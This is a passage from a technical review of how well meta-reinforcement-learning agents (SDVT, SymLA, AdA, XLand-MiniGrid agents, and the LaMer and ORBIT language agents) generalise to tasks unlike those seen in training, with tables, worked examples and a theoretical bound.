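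SDVT extends VariBAD. For each task, its encoder estimates a Gaussian belief and a set of proportions y over K subtasks. The subtasks are unlabeled, so the agent discovers them by learning to predict rewards and next states. In one run on ML10 with K = 5, the encoder assigned reaching, closing a drawer and opening a window to the same subtask. All three need a straight movement of the gripper. To invent a task, SDVT draws random proportions, and its decoder turns them into rewards. As in LDM, the states still come from a real training task.

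SDVT can be compared with SD, a version that has subtasks but no invented tasks. VariBAD and LDM form a similar pair, since LDM without invented tasks is nearly the same as VariBAD. These are success rates on held-out families, without and then with invented tasks:

| Agents | ML10 | ML45 |
|---|---|---|
| VariBAD → LDM | 14.1% → 19.8% | 22.1% → 24.8% |
| SD → SDVT, as many subtasks as training families | 30.8% → 32.8% | 23.0% → 28.1% |
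| SD → SDVT, five subtasks | 26.2% → 33.4% | 25.4% → 31.2% |

Training on invented tasks raised the average in all six comparisons, by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in every comparison except the five-subtask version on ML45. The second and third rows also include an extra network layer that helps SDVT extrapolate, so the invented tasks may not account for the whole gain in those rows.

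On ML10, dividing tasks into subtasks improved success on held-out families more than training on invented tasks did. Without invented tasks, SD scored 30.8% on these families and VariBAD scored 14.1%. SD also did much better on the training families, with 77.0% success against 58.2%. On ML45, SD's advantage on held-out families was less than one point.

Training on invented tasks lowered success on the training families in five of the six comparisons. The largest drop was on ML10, where the five-subtask agent's success rate fell from 75.5% to 62.1%.

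SDVT's best score on ML10, 33.4%, isn't comparable to the 35.8% published for RL² in 2021. Lee and colleagues explain that the 2021 paper averaged the highest success rate each family had reached, whereas they report success at the end of training. RL² succeeded in 15.1% of attempts when scored at the end of training.

These agents had trouble with the shelf task too. The observations don't include the shelf. Lee and colleagues also argue that the task contains a subtask that no training family has, so combining known subtasks in new proportions can't supply it. Lee and colleagues suggest that such tasks may need many more attempts and weight updates during the test, which SDVT is designed to avoid.

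### A learning rule tied to the order of its inputs

A third possible cause is that the agent never acquired a general way of learning. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a two-armed slot machine whose first arm pays much more in every training task. RL² will learn to pull the first arm straight away, whatever rewards it receives. That strategy is the best one in training, but it fails completely if the second arm pays more.

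Ordinary gradient descent doesn't have this bias, because it applies the same update rule to every weight. Nothing built in favours either arm, so it has to find the better one from the rewards. In RL², each number in the hidden state has its own set of trained weights, so the network can learn a different update rule for each input and action.

Kirsch and colleagues built an agent, SymLA, whose learning rule can't depend on that order. It has a small recurrent network for every pairing of an input i with an action j, and all of these networks share the same weights:

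h(i, j) ← f( h(i, j), o(i), a(j), r, messages )

Here o(i) is the i-th number in the observation, a(j) is 1 if the agent just took action j and 0 otherwise, and r is the last reward. The messages carry information between the small networks, which differ only in their hidden states h(i, j). These states start at random values. If two inputs change places, the agent learns their new roles from experience. It can also handle more inputs or actions by adding copies of the same network. After training on slot machines with eight arms, SymLA did about as well with 12 arms as it did after training on 12.

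They compared SymLA with RL² in three tests of unfamiliar tasks:

- **Shuffled inputs and actions.** On three classic control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart, the agents did about equally well with the original order. After shuffling, SymLA did as well as before and RL² failed.
- **Swapped rewards.** In a grid world, a heart was worth +1 and a trap −1. When these values changed places, RL² still went for the heart and earned negative rewards, while SymLA learned to collect the trap.
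- **A different environment.** After training only in a grid world, SymLA improved during a trial at balancing a pole. RL² didn't.

The swapped rewards also show a limit of mixing tasks. The heart was worth +1 in every training task, so the agent had only one reward function to learn. LDM's weights always add up to 1, so mixing that function with itself gives the same function, and no value of β would produce a grid where the trap is worth more than the heart.

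The first two failures may have the same cause as the walker's failure to crouch for a new reward, since RL² had trained with only one order of inputs and one assignment of rewards. Neither comparison includes a version of RL² trained on both arrangements. SymLA's design makes it learn the arrangement each time, even if the arrangement never changed during training.

That generality makes SymLA slower to learn familiar tasks. With the usual rewards, RL² collected hearts from the start, while SymLA began near zero and had to learn in every trial that hearts were rewarded. Kirsch and colleagues expect it to catch up, but not within the trial lengths they used. SymLA also needs far more computation. The published estimate is that it runs 256 times slower than RL² in both training and testing if it has as many small networks as RL² has weights.

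## Does training on more varied tasks close the gap?

Training on more varied tasks helps agents handle new combinations of familiar goals and rules, but it hasn't closed the gap on kinds of tasks missing from training. DeepMind's agent AdA trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks and improved with practice on over 80% of its test tasks, but the same generator produced the training and test tasks. On gridworld benchmarks with a million tasks each, a simpler agent still did much worse on types of goals left out of its training.

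### Two ways variety could help

If the running robot trains on target speeds from 0 to 10 m/s instead of 1 to 2 m/s, a target of 3 m/s falls inside its training range, so it should do better there even if it learns in the same way as before. Variety may also change how the network learns. If there are too many training tasks to memorise, the network may do best by acquiring a general way of learning, such as trying actions and repeating those that earn reward, which should also help on tasks outside the training distribution.

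A higher score at 3 m/s can't distinguish these explanations if training now includes that speed. A better test would keep the training speeds at 1 to 2 m/s and add other kinds of variety, such as hidden directions or different bodies. If the score at 3 m/s then rose as researchers added tasks, and mainly in later episodes, that would be evidence for a general way of learning. If it rose only as the training speeds approached 3 m/s, wider coverage would be enough to explain it. (The added tasks shouldn't teach the robot to run faster, or it could improve simply because it has a new skill.)

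*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common hypothesis that the frozen network runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm each time it chooses an action. If so, performance should improve as the history grows. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) argues that memorised training tasks can't explain such improvement when the test task is very different, such as a slot machine whose best arms are the opposite of those in training. This is a good argument against pure memorisation, but an agent could pass the test by trying the usual arms first and the others next, which wouldn't help with a task like opening a door.

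### AdA and its 25 billion tasks

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest experiment on task variety. Its agent, AdA, acts in XLand, a simulated 3D world that it sees through a first-person camera. Each task combines a terrain, some objects, a goal and a set of rules. The goal might be to hold a black cube when there isn't one in the world. A rule replaces some objects with others when a condition holds. For example, when a yellow sphere and a black cube come close together, a purple cube might replace them.

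AdA receives the goal in coded form, but some or all of the rules may be hidden, so it has to find out how to reach the goal. Some rules are dead ends that destroy an object the agent needs, so it can't just trigger them all.

Goals and rules of this kind allow more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. The main pool combined 50,000 terrains with 500,000 games, each with a goal and rules. AdA is a memory-based agent with a transformer. Its training trials had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds. (Bauer and colleagues use "trial" and "episode" the other way round.) Training took about five weeks on 64 specialised chips.

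A large pool of training tasks wasn't enough by itself, because most randomly chosen tasks are too easy or too hard to teach the agent much. Agents did far better when an automatic curriculum selected tasks at the edge of their ability than when they trained on tasks sampled uniformly from the same pool. A plain recurrent network of the same size failed to adapt, so the type of memory also mattered.

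### What AdA achieved

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. They divided its reward in the last episode of each trial by the reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. They often reported the 20th percentile, the score AdA met or exceeded on 80% of tasks, so that good results on easy tasks wouldn't hide failures on harder ones.

AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks when given more episodes. The largest gain came from one episode to two, but scores kept rising up to 13 episodes, about twice as many as in the longest training trial. Learning to adapt did not lower AdA's first-episode score, which matched that of an agent trained only on single episodes. A version trained with a longer memory and up to 24 episodes could adapt for more than half an hour.

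A second test used 30 handwritten tasks, which 100 people also attempted. AdA's median score rose with practice at least as steeply as the human players' median. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the human players reported lag.

Bauer and colleagues also varied the scale of training:

| What they varied | Range | Result on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task pool | 200 million to 25 billion tasks | Higher scores, especially for the larger network and at the 20th percentile |
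| Transformer size | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially with more episodes |
| Memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, even when the whole trial already fitted in memory |
| Terrain | One empty room or 4,000 terrains | In the empty room, networks above 42 million parameters did worse; with many terrains, scores rose up to at least 75 million |

The terrain comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets of agents had different teachers early in training. The benefit of a larger model also depends on the computing power available. When total computing power was equal, the best transformer had about 57 million parameters, because larger ones could not train for as many steps.

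Agents practised far fewer than 25 billion tasks. In the pool comparison, they trained for 25 billion steps. An episode lasts at least 75 steps, and agents ran each selected task 30 times, so they practised at most about 11 million tasks from either pool. Each of the smaller pool's 50,000 games could have come up about 200 times, compared with about 20 times for each game in the larger pool. The larger pool probably helped because its games and terrains repeated less often.

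### Were AdA's test tasks outside the training distribution?

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 tasks with new terrains and games that had not appeared in training. These games came from the same generator as the training games, with the same shapes, colours and types of rule. The results therefore show that AdA can adapt across a very broad distribution, but not how it performs outside that distribution.

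The hand-written tasks come closer to a test of that. Five of the 30 have no rules, whereas the generator always adds at least one, according to the published description. These five are therefore technically outside the training distribution, but the lack of rules makes them simpler. Other hand-written tasks call for behaviour that training rarely required. In Spacer Tool, the agent has to bring two objects together, but lifting or touching either of them destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object, which people could do but AdA couldn't. Bauer and colleagues note that such situations are extremely rare in XLand.

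Bauer and colleagues also let a human expert play the first episode of six tasks while AdA watched through its own camera. This helped on some navigation tasks, but AdA still failed Spacer Tool and a similar task in which it must transform an object before carrying it. They suggest that these two tasks are "perhaps too far out-of-distribution". The tasks may instead be very hard to learn, since the fine-tuned copy of AdA also failed them.

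AdA came out of training with a preference unrelated to its goal, even though its training pool held billions of tasks. Two of the test tasks had the same layout, with a black cube to the left and a yellow cube to the right. AdA tended to go to the black cube even when its goal was the yellow one, and it did worse on the yellow task when it had few episodes. After a demonstration, it went to the correct cube.

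### XLand-MiniGrid leaves out whole types of goal

DeepMind didn't release XLand, but Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built *XLand-MiniGrid*, a fast, open gridworld with similar rules and goals. Here the agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, so it also has to discover what earns reward. The four main benchmarks, called trivial, small, medium and high, have a million tasks each. In the trivial one, the objects needed for the goal are already on the grid, while in the others the agent may have to make them by triggering rules in the right order.

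Nikulin and colleagues trained a recurrent RL² agent on each benchmark and tested it on 4,096 tasks with 25 episodes each. Its performance was far from optimal, particularly at the 20th percentile. They then trained it on the most varied benchmark for a trillion steps, ten times as many as AdA's main run, but its performance did not improve significantly.

In a harder test, the agent trained on all the rules but only some types of goal, and was then tested on the missing types. A large gap remained on every benchmark, including the trivial one. The trivial benchmark has no rules to work out, so the difficulty must lie mostly in discovering or pursuing an unfamiliar goal.

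This test is better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than AdA's results on 1,000 newly sampled tasks, and it shows that a large number of tasks can include little variety. A benchmark can contain a million combinations of objects, rules and goals but only a few types of goal. An agent can then do well in training by finding out which type applies. However, the agent in this test was much simpler than AdA and used the kind of recurrent network that failed to adapt in XLand. A stronger agent might narrow the gap, and Nikulin and colleagues describe their test as preliminary.

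### Training on random environments

Researchers can also generate the entire environment at random instead of combining hand-designed rules. *ICR-RL* (2025) describes OmniRL, a transformer trained on a vast set of decision processes with random transitions and rewards. OmniRL learns from histories produced by several types of policy, and it uses its own history in a new process to adapt to it. *ICR-RL* calls the approach effective but notes that OmniRL needs massive training on this kind of data and handles only discrete environments, which rules out continuous control of a robot arm.

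Random environments have one attraction for the question of general learning. There are no doors, drawers or standard goals to recognise, so a network has less to gain from memorising them. In one narrow case, researchers have worked out what a network learns instead. The network is a simplified transformer that predicts the value of a state, meaning the discounted sum of future rewards from there under a fixed policy. After training on random processes, each of its layers carries out one step of a standard method called temporal-difference learning:

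w ← w + Σᵢ (Rᵢ + γ w·φ′ᵢ − w·φᵢ) φᵢ

Here φᵢ is a list of numbers describing a state, Rᵢ is the reward that follows, φ′ᵢ describes the next state and γ is the discount factor. The value estimate for a state is w·φ. The term in brackets is the error in that estimate, measured against the reward and the estimate for the next state.

For example, a process might have a single state, described by φ = 1, that always leads back to itself and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.5, the state's true value is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Starting from w = 0, successive layers give 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. A network that has learned this rule can apply it to rewards of any size. If the reward were 100, its layers would give 100, 150 and 175 on the way to 200, even if no training process gave a reward above 1.

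Wang, Chandra and Zhang proved that the prediction error disappears as the number of layers grows. They also proved that weights implementing this rule are among those that minimise the training loss, which helps explain why ordinary training can find them.

This is the clearest example of training that produces a general way of learning, but it covers only a small part of what a meta-RL agent does. In the proof, the network receives the reward and transition probabilities for every state, so it doesn't need to explore. It also predicts values without choosing actions. The proof therefore doesn't address exploration, which is what the agents had trouble with when they failed to find goals in unfamiliar cells of Lee and Chung's grid.

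### Language-model agents

Language models start with a lot of knowledge from their training text, so they may need fewer tasks to learn how to adapt. Meta-RL rewards them over a whole trial of several episodes, with earlier episodes kept in context.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a model with 4 billion parameters in this way. Their method, LaMer, allows up to three episodes and stops when one succeeds. After each failure, the model writes a short reflection on what went wrong. Training credits an action in the first episode with

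G = g₁ + 0.6 g₂ + 0.36 g₃

where g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the returns of the three episodes. A small example with two episodes shows why this encourages exploration. Suppose a cautious first attempt succeeds 50% of the time, and a second attempt after a failure succeeds 20% of the time. An exploratory first attempt succeeds only 30% of the time, but after a failure the second succeeds 80% of the time. Ordinary training prefers the cautious attempt, by 0.50 to 0.30. LaMer's objective prefers the exploratory one, by 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.64 to 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.56.

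In environments where the model had trained, LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14 on MineSweeper and 19 on Webshop, a simulated online shop. Both methods used the same number of episodes for each weight update. Jiang and colleagues report that LaMer also beat ordinary reinforcement learning on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a cleaner test on unfamiliar games. The researchers used a method called ORBIT to train a model on five games: rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack. They then froze the model and tested it on two others. In Maze, the model must find its way through an unknown map while seeing only the neighbouring cells. In Mastermind, it must guess a hidden sequence from feedback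 on its guesses. Each trial had three episodes, and the training reward was the number of episodes the model solved.

The comparison model trained on the same five games with ordinary single-episode reinforcement learning. These are success rates in the third episode for the version with 8 billion parameters:

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the games | 0.22 | 0.27 |
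| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| ORBIT | 0.55 | 0.59 |

Both trained models had the same variety of games, so variety can't explain ORBIT's lead. On Mastermind, training on the five games made the ordinary model slightly worse, while ORBIT more than doubled the original success rate. An episode of Mastermind allows only three guesses, so a model that uses feedback from earlier episodes has a large advantage by the third. ORBIT's success rate rose with each episode on both games, whereas the ordinary model's soon levelled off or fell.

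On Maze, ordinary training improved performance by 23 points, compared with 33 for ORBIT. The two models also explored similar amounts. After failing the first episode, ORBIT visited an average of 4.7 new cells in the second, compared with 4.1 for the ordinarily trained model and 1.6 for the model before training. Much of ORBIT's improvement on Maze therefore came from practising varied games, and a smaller part came from training across episodes.

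Lin and colleagues also trained versions with 4 and 14 billion parameters. Third-episode success rose with size, while first-episode success changed little and sometimes fell. The largest version matched GPT-5.2, a commercial model from OpenAI. To compare sizes, they chose each model's best checkpoint by third-episode success, which may make those scores somewhat too high.

The two games may not have been entirely new to the model. It had probably read about mazes and Mastermind before ORBIT's training began, and its instructions stated the aim of the game. Mastermind is also similar to Wordle, since the player of either game uses feedback to find a hidden sequence. ORBIT's results show that a language model can learn to use its failures in a new game whose aim it understands, whereas an agent in XLand-MiniGrid also has to work out the aim.

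### What a theoretical bound adds

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, derives a limit on how much average return can fall between training and test tasks. With rewards between 0 and 1, it can take this form:

average drop ≤ [ √(2D) + √(2I₁/n) + √(2I₂/n) ] / (1 − γ)

The terms are as follows:

- n is the number of training tasks, and γ is the discount factor.
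- D is the KL divergence between the training and test distributions, which is zero when they are the same.
- I₁ measures how much the agent's shared weights reveal about the particular tasks it trained on.
- I₂ adds up how much each task-specific policy reveals about its own task, beyond what the shared weights already reveal.

More training tasks reduce the second term. The third can remain even with infinitely many tasks, because I₂ also grows with n. The first doesn't contain n, so adding tasks from the same distribution doesn't change it. In XLand-MiniGrid, the gap persists despite a million tasks, which is consistent with the formula. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so the drop need not be large.

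The limit is also loose. Suppose 80% of training tasks involve running and 20% jumping, while test tasks are split equally. Then

D = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.19

and the first term alone allows a drop of √0.39, or 62%, of the highest possible return. If D reaches 0.5, the limit allows a drop of 100% and provides no information.

D can be infinite when training is broader than the test. For example, if the robot trains at 0 to 10 m/s and is tested only at 2 to 3 m/s, this form of the divergence is infinite because most training tasks can't appear in the test. The bound therefore can't show whether broader training helps.

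Liu gives a separate bound for agents trained on a broad set of tasks and tested on a narrow one, based on a related measure of how sensitive the agent is to its sample of tasks. The bound adds up one term for every training task but divides by the number of tasks relevant to the test. If the training set doubles without gaining any relevant tasks, the average term has to halve to keep the bound the same. Adding weakly related tasks may therefore help little.

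These results apply to algorithms that use shared weights to produce separate policy parameters for each task, as MAML does. To apply them to RL² or PEARL, we would have to treat RL²'s hidden state or PEARL's task belief as those parameters, which is awkward for RL² because its hidden state changes at every step. Liu derives a more detailed bound only for a gradient-based learner similar to MAML, with random noise added to its updates.

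### Are 45 task families too few?

MAML scored about the same on Meta-World's held-out families whether it had trained on 10, 25 or 45 others. The usual reply is that 45 is still a small number, so the increase from 10 may be too small to show an effect. Nikulin and colleagues say that agents need thousands of different tasks to generalise, and in MetaBFM's ColorGrid experiments, a conventional agent likewise needed many environments and reward functions.

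More varied training can help, but the number of tasks can't be all that matters. Training on XLand-MiniGrid's million tasks didn't prepare an agent for types of goal missing from those tasks, while training on five games was enough to improve a language model on two new ones. Training seems to help most when it varies the same thing that the test changes. Meta-World varies object positions widely, which teaches an agent to find a hidden position but does little to prepare it for an unfamiliar object or movement.

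Unlike most of these other tests, a new manipulation family in Meta-World may also require a movement that the arm has never mastered, such as placing a puck on a shelf. A new rule in XLand usually requires the agent to walk, pick up and put down objects in a new order, and it has practised those actions in thousands of tasks. Training on thousands of manipulation families might supply the missing movements, but the benefit would then come at least partly from wider coverage. AdA's failure at Spacer Tool suggests that even a huge pool of tasks can miss some of the movements needed.
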